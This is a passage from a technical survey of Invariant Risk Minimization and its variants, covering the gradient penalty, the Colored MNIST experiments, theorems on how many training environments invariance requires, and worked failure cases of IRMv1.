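A more flexible w would detect more violations, but the gradient penalty does not extend to it. The penalty works because any point where a convex function has zero gradient is a minimum. The risk is convex in a linear classifier but generally not in a nonlinear one, where a point with zero gradient may be only a saddle point. In 2021, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* called the enforcement of nonlinear invariance "a completely open research problem".

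Several later methods compare gradients between environments instead of pushing each one to zero. *Moment Alignment* (2025) explains that the variance of the gradients across environments equals their average squared size minus the squared size of their average. In a well-trained classifier the average gradient is near zero, so a penalty on the variance is nearly the same as the IRMv1 penalty. For the pooled rule in the table, the two derivatives are 0.59 and −0.59, so their average is zero and their variance equals their average squared size.

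### Estimating the penalty from batches

Neural networks usually train on small random batches, which biases the penalty upward. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the square of that estimate exceeds the true squared gradient on average by the variance of the noise. For example, if the true gradient is zero and the estimate has a standard error of 0.1, its square averages 0.01. With λ = 100,000, a perfectly invariant model would then receive an average penalty of 1,000, far more than any ordinary loss.

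Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by drawing two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. The errors in the two batches are independent, so the product is correct on average. A single product can be negative even though the true penalty cannot. One version of the training loop is:

```
repeat until training ends:
    risk = 0
    penalty = 0
    for each training environment e:
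        draw two separate batches, A and B, from e
        gA = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ on A, at w = 1
        gB = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ on B, at w = 1
        risk = risk + mean loss of Φ on A and B together
        penalty = penalty + gA × gB
    take one gradient step on Φ to reduce risk + λ × penalty
```

w stays fixed. Reducing the penalty requires differentiating a derivative, which standard software does automatically. The paper's short program multiplies the risk by 0.00001 instead of multiplying the penalty by 100,000, which leaves the solution unchanged but keeps the gradient descent steps manageable.

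### The synthetic experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on an enlarged version of the three-variable model, in which X₁ and X₂ each have ten dimensions. They drew 1,000 samples from each of three training environments, labelled e = 0.2, 2 and 5, where e sets the standard deviation of some of the noise. Three choices with two options each gave eight variants:

- The method sees either the original variables or a scrambled version, in which a rotation mixes the causes and effects together.
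- Either there are no hidden variables, or a ten-dimensional hidden variable influences X₁, Y and X₂.
- The noise that changes between environments is either the noise in Y or the noise in X₂.

Because the true equations are known, *Invariant Risk Minimization* compares the learned coefficients with the correct ones after undoing any scrambling. It reports the squared error of the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero.

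IRM had the most accurate weights of both kinds in all eight variants. Its errors were in most cases orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's, and it also outperformed ICP by a large margin. ICP rejected most variables, so its errors on the causes were large. The scrambled variants are the most relevant to images because each measured variable in them mixes causes and effects. No subset of these variables is the correct one for ICP to find, but IRM can learn a suitable combination of them.

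These conditions are favourable because the data came from a linear model, the kind IRM was fitting, and the environments differed widely, with a 25-fold range in the standard deviation of the noise. The hidden variable is the only part of the design that violates the assumptions. λ was chosen by cross-validation on the environment e = 5.

### Colored MNIST

The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became a standard test for this kind of method. It turns the MNIST images of handwritten digits into a problem in which colour is a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed each example in four steps:

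1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to obtain the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label to obtain a colour code, and flip the code with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

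The digit's shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment because of the label noise in step 2. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments. In the test environment the relation is reversed, so a model that relies on colour alone is right only 10% of the time. The label noise is essential because without it, shape would be the better predictor and ordinary training would be unlikely to favour colour.

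The penalty is larger for a model that uses only colour than for one that uses only shape. Trained on the pooled environments, the colour model learns to give its prediction a probability of 85%. This is too confident for the first environment and not confident enough for the second, and the derivatives with respect to w are about 0.087 and −0.087. The shape model gives its prediction a probability of 75%, which is correct in both environments, so its derivatives are zero. But its average cross-entropy is 0.56, against 0.42 for the colour model. The colour model's squared derivative is only 0.0075, so λ has to exceed about 19 for the shape model to have the lower objective. An even larger λ is needed for the shape model to beat rules that combine the two features, for the same reason that some weight stayed on X₂ in the linear example.

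The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten training runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM did far worse than guessing in the test environment, so it clearly relied on colour. Its training accuracy exceeded 85%, the highest average accuracy that any rule based on shape and colour can achieve in these environments, so the network had probably also memorized some of the flipped labels.

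IRM lost more than 16 points of training accuracy but gained almost 50 points of test accuracy. The greyscale model receives no colour information, so its accuracy shows how well the same kind of network can do using shape alone. IRM's test accuracy was about 6 points lower than the greyscale model's. The greyscale model's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points between training and test, while IRM's fell by 3.9, which suggests that IRM still made some use of colour.

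Arjovsky and colleagues checked the invariance more directly by plotting, for each environment, how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. Under perfect invariance, the curves would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few examples fall there for the penalty to detect a difference. Some of the curves also had shapes that no linear classifier can produce, so a nonlinear form of invariance might have helped.

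The result depended on careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the set-up, the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials. The network had three layers and trained for 501 passes in batches of 25,000 images. The penalty had little weight during the first 190 steps, after which λ jumped to about 91,257. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses a similar schedule on Colored MNIST, holding λ at 1 for between 50 and 250 steps and then raising it to a random value between 100 and 1,000,000.

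*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) found that the original program worked on Colored MNIST only when λ jumped after roughly 200 to 300 steps. Adding batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, made the results consistently good even without a jump. One likely reason for the sensitivity to timing is the useless solution at zero, since a penalty that dominates from the start may keep the network's predictions nearly constant before it has learned to recognize digits.

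Colored MNIST also satisfies IRM's central assumption by design, since the relation between shape and label is identical in all three environments. The experiment therefore shows that a neural network can find an invariant relation in images when one exists and the environments differ in the right way, but it is not evidence that hospitals or countries differ in this way. It also doesn't favor IRM over other invariance methods. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching P(Φ|Y) could in principle solve the task equally well, because the mix of digits and the label frequencies are the same in every environment.

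### When ordinary training may be enough

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students, one of whom argues that many practical problems may not need IRM. In most image datasets, the label records what a person said on seeing the picture, so the pixels cause the label through the annotator's judgement. If annotators everywhere judge in the same way and almost always agree, P(Y|X) is already stable and ERM has a good chance of success. Schölkopf and colleagues treat digit recognition as anticausal because they take the label to be the digit the writer intended rather than the one a reader saw.

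Some labels are not produced from the input. The dialogue gives the example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The tumour causes both the image and the biopsy result, so P(Y|X) may well change between hospitals, and searching for invariant features is more useful here.

Even when P(Y|X) is stable, ERM may fail to learn it from limited data. When a model has more parameters than training examples, many solutions fit the data, and standard training tends to find simple ones. Spurious features are often simpler to use. For example, a patch of green is simpler than the outline of a cow. In an artificial example from the dialogue, predicting the label from its causes takes weights of about a million, while predicting it from its effects takes weights of about a millionth. With few examples, a preference for small weights favours predicting from the effects.

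According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, ERM is also essentially the best available method when the training and test environments are random draws from the same population of environments, the goal is a low average error, and nothing else is known about the problem. IRM is meant for test environments outside the range of the training data, and it needs training environments that differ enough to reveal which relations are stable.

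## How many training environments invariance needs

IRM enforces invariance only in the training environments. A feature could, for example, have the same relation to the label in two training hospitals by coincidence but a different relation in a third hospital. Each additional training environment makes this coincidence less likely. The number needed depends mainly on how many spurious features there are and how flexible the representation is.

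### The guarantee for linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models, their Theorem 9. It assumes that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε,

where Z₁ is a set of hidden features, γ is the same in every environment, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. A second set of hidden features, Z₂, can have any correlation with Z₁ and ε, and this correlation can change between environments. The data contain only X, a list of d variables that mix Z₁ and Z₂ linearly, and some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from X. The three-variable example fits this description, with the cause as Z₁ and the effect as Z₂. Unlike the identification theorem for ICP, this one does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or a specific type of intervention.

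Suppose that a linear representation Φ satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment. Let r be its rank, the number of independent combinations of the d variables that it keeps. The theorem states that the resulting predictor is invariant in all environments if the training environments lie in "linear general position". This requires more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and they must also differ in enough directions. To make the second requirement exact, take any coefficients v other than the correct ones, and let x be the difference between the two. In each environment, the gradient of the squared error at v is twice the vector

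E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε].

For every wrong v, the vectors from the training environments must span more than d − r dimensions. IRM's constraint implies that Φ maps each vector to zero, because otherwise refitting the classifier would reduce the error in the environment it came from. But a representation of rank r maps only d − r dimensions to zero, so only the correct coefficients can satisfy the constraint.

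For 20 variables and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives 20 − 10 + 2 = 12, so the theorem requires at least 13 environments. A representation of rank 5 needs 20, and one of rank 1 needs 40. Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that representations that keep more information need fewer environments. However, a higher rank makes the constraint harder to satisfy. A representation of rank 20 would need two environments, but it satisfies the constraint only if the regression on all 20 variables is the same in both. In that case, ERM would also find the invariant rule.

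More training environments help little if they are alike. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as one environment. Splitting a dataset by the value of some variable creates differences, but it can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues show that environments that differ are normally in general position, since the covariance matrices that violate it form a set of measure zero.

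The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-variable example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires at least four environments, but two were enough. Two were also enough for Colored MNIST, which the theorem does not cover because the network is nonlinear. Arjovsky and colleagues call their result pessimistic for this reason. They hoped to show that each new environment also removes one degree of freedom from a nonlinear representation, but they could not find a suitable version of general position and prove that it usually holds.

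### More environments than spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that Theorem 9 does not connect the rank of Φ to IRM's objective, so it gives no guarantee for the solution IRM finds. The theorem also does not cover the case of too few environments. The number of environments it requires grows with the number of observed variables, even if only a few hidden features generate them. For an image of 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives 853 environments.

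They therefore study classification in a simple model, with unlimited data from each environment:

- The label y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
- The invariant features z_c are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
- The d_e spurious features z_e are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment.
- The input x is a function of z_c and z_e from which both can be recovered.

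The aim is to find the optimal invariant predictor, which uses all of the invariant features z_c and none of the spurious features z_e. Let E be the number of training environments, and suppose the input is a linear function of the features. By Theorem 5.1, if E > d_e, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM's exact solution then relies on spurious features, however large the dataset.

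Suppose, for example, that two spurious features each have variance 1, and that their means are the label times μ₁ = (2, 1) in the first training environment and the label times μ₂ = (1, 2) in the second. Each feature alone has a different relation to the label in the two environments. But their sum divided by √2, which is the projection of z_e onto the direction (1, 1)/√2, has a mean of 3/√2 (about 2.12) times the label in both. The optimal coefficient for such a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, or about 4.24 in both environments, so the feature satisfies IRM's invariance constraint. In a test environment with μ₃ = (−2, −1), the mean becomes −2.12 times the label, and the feature is evidence for the wrong class.

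In the table, the data also include one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1, and both labels are equally common. The classifiers are optimal for the training environments.

| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious combination | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Both | 1.0% | 93.2% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM selects the one with the lowest training risk, which uses both features. The spurious combination has the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments, so a better penalty or more data would not help, and methods that match P(Φ) or P(Φ|Y) would not exclude it either.

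A third training environment with mean (3, 1) would reveal that the combination is not invariant, because its optimal coefficient there is about 5.66. An environment with mean (3, 0) would not, because that mean lies on the same line as the first two. In general, a direction p passes the test if p·μ_e is the same multiple of σ_e² in every environment. This gives one linear equation per environment, with d_e unknowns. If the means are linearly independent, a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than unknowns.

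The second row of the table illustrates Theorem 5.3. If there are no more environments than spurious features, and the means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies IRM's constraint using only spurious features. Provided that the labels are not too unbalanced, this predictor has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where its signal is strong enough relative to the invariant features' signal. In simulations with various numbers of features, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that such a predictor usually existed until the number of environments reached roughly d_e − d_c, where d_c is the number of invariant features.

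Theorem 5.1 is more favourable than Theorem 9 in that it requires fewer environments. If 10 of 20 hidden features are invariant and 10 are spurious, 11 environments suffice instead of 13, and the number does not rise if the same features generate thousands of pixels. But 11 is also the minimum, at least in this model. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious features than invariant ones, and fewer environments than features of either kind. For example, if each country in a photo dataset is an environment, the background, lighting, camera and season could easily provide more spurious features than there are countries.

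### Nonlinear representations

With a nonlinear representation, even more than d_e environments give no such protection. In Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but behaves like ERM elsewhere. Like the watermark rule, it applies different rules in different regions of the input space.

The construction draws balls in the space of spurious features around μ_e and −μ_e for each environment, where the training data concentrate. Inside the balls, Φ outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it also outputs the spurious features, and the classifier weights these exactly as ERM would. Almost no training data lie outside the balls, so the predictor is nearly identical to the optimal invariant predictor during training. If a new environment has a different mean, most of its data fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the ERM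 solution.

With 100 spurious features of variance 1 and ten training environments, a typical example lies about 10 units from the mean of its class, and balls of radius about 14 leave out fewer than four in a million training examples. The penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction (about 10⁻¹¹ here) times a factor that depends on the number and size of the features. The theorem also guarantees that the predictor matches ERM on at least 99.95% of the examples from any new environment whose mean is more than about 44 units from the centre of every ball. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that such environments need not be unusual. If the environments' means are themselves Gaussian, their typical separation also grows with the square root of the number of features, and the required distance is larger only by a factor that grows very slowly with E.

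If the new environment reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, and the ERM classifier was reasonably accurate in every training environment, the error exceeds 97.5% minus the small share of examples that fall inside the balls. Increasing λ helps little because the penalty it multiplies is almost zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the number of examples needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with the number of spurious features. They extend each of their theorems to several objectives proposed to succeed IRM.

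The theorem proves that the deceptive predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. A neural network might well learn a simpler function that ignores the spurious features everywhere. But IRM's objective does not favour that function, so a guarantee would have to rely on something else, such as a restriction on Φ or a known tendency of the training procedure. If the training environments covered all the environments that could occur, the balls would leave no gaps, but according to Rosenfeld and colleagues, ERM could then be expected to work just as well.

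### When the invariant features determine the label

In the Gaussian model, the spurious features carry information about the label that the invariant features lack. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study the opposite case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where the invariant features contain all the information the input carries about the label. They call such features fully informative and consider them normal for photographs labelled by people, since an annotator who can see a cow clearly does not need the pasture to identify it. The digit in Colored MNIST is only partially informative, because the colour also carries information about which labels were flipped. In earlier work on a variant of Colored MNIST with a fully informative digit, IRM did no better than ERM.

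Their simplest example has two binary inputs. The first, the invariant one, is 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equals the label. The second, the spurious one, equals the first with a probability above one half that differs between environments. Consider the rule

predict 1 if X_inv + 0.9·X_spu > 0.95.

The rule classifies all four combinations of inputs correctly, so it has zero error in every training environment and satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss counts errors. Even infinitely many environments of this kind would not exclude it. But when X_spu is 3 in a test environment, the rule predicts 1 even if X_inv is 0.

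The range of feature values therefore matters here as well as the number of environments. Ahuja and colleagues study linear classification, where a linear boundary in the invariant features determines the label, apart from random flips with a fixed probability. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if the training values of the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap around the boundary, while test values can lie anywhere. A one-dimensional analogy is a dataset where one class has only values below 2 and the other only values above 4. Any threshold between 2 and 4 fits the data, so the correct label for 3 is unknown. Linear regression avoids this problem because the slope, once known, applies at every value.

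The guarantee therefore requires support overlap, which means that every value the invariant features take in the test environment also occurs in some training environment. How often each value occurs can change freely. If the combinations of invariant and spurious features in the test environment also occur in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, which is consistent with the argument of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With unlimited data, even rare training pictures of cows on sand are then enough. If the spurious features can take new values, both methods fail.

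To handle new values of the spurious features, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation with the least information, measured by entropy, among those that predict equally well. In the example with two binary inputs, suppose that the spurious input matches the invariant one 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both inputs has an entropy of 1.47 bits. One that keeps either input alone has an entropy of 1 bit, but only the invariant input gives zero error, so the bottleneck selects it.

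The invariance constraint is still needed alongside the bottleneck. Suppose two binary causes jointly predict the label with 75% accuracy, while a single binary effect predicts it with 80% accuracy in one environment and 90% in another. Training with the bottleneck alone would select the effect because it is simpler and more accurate than the causes. The invariance constraint excludes the effect because its accuracy differs between environments.

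The combined method, IB-IRM, adds a third term to the IRMv1 objective, proportional to the variance of the predictor's output. Variance is easier to compute than entropy, and it limits entropy because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the exact version of IB-IRM succeeds in two settings. With fully informative features, it requires overlap only for the invariant features, if the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, continuous noise. In linear regression with partially informative features, it requires more than 2d environments in general position, as IRM does in their version of Theorem 9. ERM with the bottleneck succeeds only in the first setting, and IRM without the bottleneck succeeds only in the second.

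The experiments only partly support this. The table gives results for three artificial problems, each with three training environments. The "oracle" learned from data with the spurious features shuffled to remove their correlation with the label.

| Problem | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, partially informative (squared error) | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
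| Classification, fully informative (error rate) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Classification, partially informative (error rate) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

In the first problem, IRM reduced the error, and the bottleneck made that reduction slightly smaller. The bottleneck solved the second problem completely. In the third, every method was close to random guessing.

The choice of training algorithm can also matter when many rules fit equally well. In the example with two binary inputs, gradient descent eventually finds the rule that ignores the spurious input, even under ERM, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that in one setting the bottleneck reduces the weight on the spurious input to 0.1% of the weight on the invariant one while ERM's ratio is still at least 9%. Gradient descent is biased towards the ideal rule only in simple cases like this one, so it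 is not a general way around the impossibility result.

### Identifying the hidden features

Another response to the nonlinear failure is to require Φ to explain the inputs as well as the labels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns hidden variables from which it can regenerate its input. An ordinary variational autoencoder is not identifiable, meaning different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well. Previous work showed that the hidden variables can be identified, up to their order and a simple transformation of each, if an additional observed variable changes their distribution suitably. That result assumed that the hidden variables are independent of each other once the additional variable is known.

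Lu and colleagues use the label and the environment as the additional information, and they allow the hidden variables to depend on each other. Their method, iCaRL, has three steps:

1. Learn the hidden variables.
2. Use causal discovery to find which of them are direct causes of the label.
3. Train a classifier on those causes alone.

Lu and colleagues prove that the first step identifies the hidden variables up to simple transformations and that the second can find all the direct causes. This gives a guarantee for unseen environments even when both the representation and the classifier are nonlinear. An earlier game-theoretic version of IRM also allowed nonlinear models, but they point out that it guaranteed invariance only across the training environments.

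The deceptive representation of Rosenfeld and colleagues would not fit this scheme because it discards the spurious features inside the balls and so could not regenerate most of the training inputs. This protection depends on strong assumptions. Given the label and the environment, the hidden variables must follow a distribution from the general exponential family. No unmeasured factor may influence several variables in the model. The process that turns hidden variables into inputs must also be the same in every environment, including new ones, since otherwise the hidden variables could not be inferred there. A hospital that buys a new type of scanner might violate this last assumption even if the disease and its causes stay the same.

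### Environments drawn at random

A weaker goal removes the need for most assumptions about causes and features. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume, as Blanchard and colleagues did, that the training and test environments are independent random draws from one population. They also assume that at least one classifier in the class being considered has a reasonably low error, such as 30%, in every environment. Their goal is a classifier whose error stays below a threshold τ in all but a small fraction of new environments. This is stricter than a low average error, but it does not bound the worst-case risk, because the error may still be high in rare environments.

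Dwork and colleagues pick the classifier whose largest error across the training environments is lowest, rather than using IRM. For example, there might be only two classifiers to choose from, one with an error of 30% in every environment and the other with an error of 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest. Their method picks the first, while ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%. If τ is 30%, the second classifier fails in half of the environments.

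On Colored MNIST, this method would choose colour, whose largest training error is 20%, over shape, whose error is 25%. Assuming that training environments are drawn at random rules this out in most cases. Suppose that 10% of all environments reverse the colours, as the test environment does. A random sample of 50 training environments then has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of them, which would raise the colour rule's largest training error to 90%.

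That calculation covers a single rule, but a learner chooses among many, so Dwork and colleagues define the domain shattering dimension. For a chosen margin α, a set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α throughout the first group and above τ throughout the second. A learner then cannot predict from a classifier's good results in some of these environments how it will perform in the others. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

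If this dimension is D and there are n training environments, the fraction of new environments where the chosen classifier has an error above τ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order

(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The theorem assumes that the best classifier's error is below τ by slightly more than the margin in every environment, and that each training environment has enough data to estimate every classifier's error accurately. Apart from the logarithmic factor, doubling the number of environments halves the bound. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for any algorithm, but it applies to a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter error threshold, so it does not show that every problem needs this many environments.

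The domain shattering dimension is at most of the order of d_VC log(1/α), where d_VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It can be much smaller, and is 1 if all the environments are sufficiently similar, however flexible the classifiers are. The upper bound implies that a class that can be learned from enough examples in a single environment can also be learned from enough random environments. This is consistent with the negative results for IRM, which concern the worst case over every possible value of the spurious features. In the earlier example, μ₃ = (−2, −1) could be an environment so rare that no sample of realistic size contains it.

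### How many examples per environment

The theorems for IRM assume unlimited data in each training environment, and Dwork and colleagues assume accurate error estimates. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many examples each environment needs. The paper assumes a bounded loss, a class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension and a margin condition that limits how ambiguous the labels are. Each environment can have its own best classifier. For E environments and a tolerance ε, the stated requirement has the form

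N ≥ a/(ε²E) + b/ε,

where N is the average number of examples per environment, and a and b are constants. With the paper's illustrative constants and ε = 0.1, this is about 971 examples for one environment and 142 for ten, and it never falls below 50.

However, the proof wrongly claims that the classifier with the lowest pooled training loss does at least as well, on average, as a separate classifier fitted to each environment. The separate classifiers do at least as well as the pooled one, because each has the lowest possible training loss in its own environment by definition. If two environments give opposite labels to every input, the best classifier for each makes no mistakes there, but any single classifier is wrong half of the time on average, no matter how much data there is. The bound therefore holds only when one classifier is best in every environment, and otherwise the formula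 can greatly understate the problem. The paper has no experiments that might have revealed the error.

A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), considers training with a penalty on complex models. It calls a classifier stable if replacing one training environment changes its average loss only slightly, and derives error bounds that tighten as stability improves. From its main result, which covers kernel methods with a convex loss, it concludes that small datasets need a stronger penalty. This advice is plausible, but the stated rate does not follow from the proof, which rescales the error without rescaling the stability. For a fixed classifier with losses between 0 and 1, replacing one of E environments changes the average by at most 1/E. The theorem would then make the sampling error about E times smaller than the ordinary random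 fluctuation of an average over that many examples.

The bounds in both papers also include a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which no amount of training data can reduce. For losses between 0 and 1, the term in the second paper is 2√2 times the average Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This term alone is about 1.6 for the training and test environments of Colored MNIST, so the bound provides no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

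## Where the gradient penalty fails, and the proposed repairs

IRMv1 can fail in ways that more environments and more data do not fix. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two binary inputs and find a case where IRMv1's predictor relies on the spurious input more than ERM's does, even with unlimited data.

### A problem with two binary inputs

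The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs X₁ and X₂ stand for the digit's shape and colour. X₁ differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ differs from Y 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Under squared error, the best invariant rule uses only X₁ and predicts the mean label, which is 0.8 when X₁ = 1 and −0.8 when X₁ = −1.

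The problem is symmetric, so it is enough to consider rules whose prediction changes sign when both inputs do. Two numbers describe such a rule: a, its prediction when both inputs are 1, and b, its prediction when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the error, which means that E[f²] = E[fY] in each environment:

0.74a² + 0.26b² = 0.70a + 0.10b

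0.70a² + 0.30b² = 0.65a + 0.15b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.04(a² − b²) = 0.05(a − b), so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, both equal 0 or both equal 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, one equals 0.956 and the other 0.294, in either order.

Of these four rules, the one with a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 has the lowest training loss. IRMv1 therefore approaches this rule, which uses both inputs, as λ goes to infinity. The table gives half the mean squared error of each rule.

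| Rule | a | b | Loss, X₂ wrong 20% of the time | Loss, X₂ wrong 25% of the time | Test loss, X₂ wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Invariant rule (X₁ only) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mixed rule (IRMv1, λ → ∞) | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the ERM rule they give has a loss of 0.30. The ranking is the same with either value.

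Raising λ makes the result worse because it moves the solution from the ERM rule towards the mixed rule. Adding environments does not necessarily help either, because any two environments of this kind already determine which rules have zero penalty in all such environments. The mixed rule remains the choice for any number of environments, as long as X₂ disagrees with Y less than 28% of the time in each.

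Except for the zero rule, all the rules in the table predict the sign of X₁, so they are 90% accurate in every environment, including the test environment. This limits the damage, but the rules still differ in confidence. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1 in the test environment, the mean label is 0.98, but the mixed rule predicts 0.29.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Full IRM requires each prediction to equal the mean label at that feature value. The mixed rule violates this in both training environments. When both inputs are 1, it predicts 0.956, while the mean labels are 0.946 and 0.929. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, it predicts 0.294, while the mean labels are 0.385 and 0.5. The rule is therefore too confident when the inputs agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel exactly in the derivative, so multiplying both predictions by the same number cannot reduce the loss,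 although adjusting them separately would.

Zero penalty is therefore necessary for invariance but not sufficient. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that a solution of the full constrained IRM problem minimizes the worst-case risk under certain conditions. This guarantee need not carry over to IRMv1, which in the two-input example approximates a different problem with a different solution.

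This fault can show up in a model's calibration but not in its accuracy. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and the mixed rule's probabilities do not. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compares versions of IRM by their calibration.

The original Colored MNIST, the best-known test of IRMv1, does not have this problem with squared error. If X₁ disagrees with Y at a rate α, the extra solutions must satisfy a + b = 1/(1 − 2α) and a² + b² = 1, which is possible only if α is at most about 14.6%. The label noise in Colored MNIST is 25%, so the only solutions are the invariant rule and zero. Kamath and colleagues find that the penalty also fails with the logistic loss when X₁ disagrees with Y 5% of the time and X₂ disagrees with Y 10% of the time in one training environment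 and 20% in the other.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on both versions of Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which gave it an advantage over ERM, so Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random and compared 100 runs. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original version. The two were about equal on the version with 10% label noise, so the networks did not fully reproduce IRMv1's disadvantage. The disadvantage was more apparent with a network that processes shape and colour separately, as the idealized example does.

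### Invariant predictors with unequal risks

Even full IRM can pick the wrong predictor when there are several invariant ones. In a second example from Kamath and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. Each input therefore gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both.

The distribution of X₁ is fixed, but X₂ equals zero more often in some environments than in others, and a zero gives no information about the label. The predictor based on X₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The predictor based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 and increases with the share of zeros. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects X₂. In an environment with θ close to 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero and its predictor has a loss of nearly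 0.50, no better than always predicting zero.

ICP's stricter condition would not help, because the whole distribution of Y given the feature is the same across environments for both predictors. Requiring the joint distribution of the feature and Y to be the same would exclude X₂, but no predictor can meet that requirement if the frequencies of Y differ between environments.

### Finite samples

With real data, the measured frequencies never agree exactly between environments, so exact invariance usually disappears. Kamath and colleagues illustrated this with three training environments in which X₁ is wrong 25% of the time and X₂ is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these rates, requiring a zero penalty gives the invariant rule. They then changed the rates for X₁ to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and those for X₂ to 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2%. Deviations of half a percentage point are typical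 of samples of several thousand examples. After this change, the only rule they found that satisfied the constraint was the one that always predicts zero.

IRMv1 is more tolerant because its penalty doesn't have to reach zero. For small λ, the exact and altered rates gave similar results, but above a certain λ the solution for the altered rates jumped to zero. So λ has to be large enough to suppress the spurious input but small enough to tolerate sampling error, and it can be increased only as the dataset grows. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

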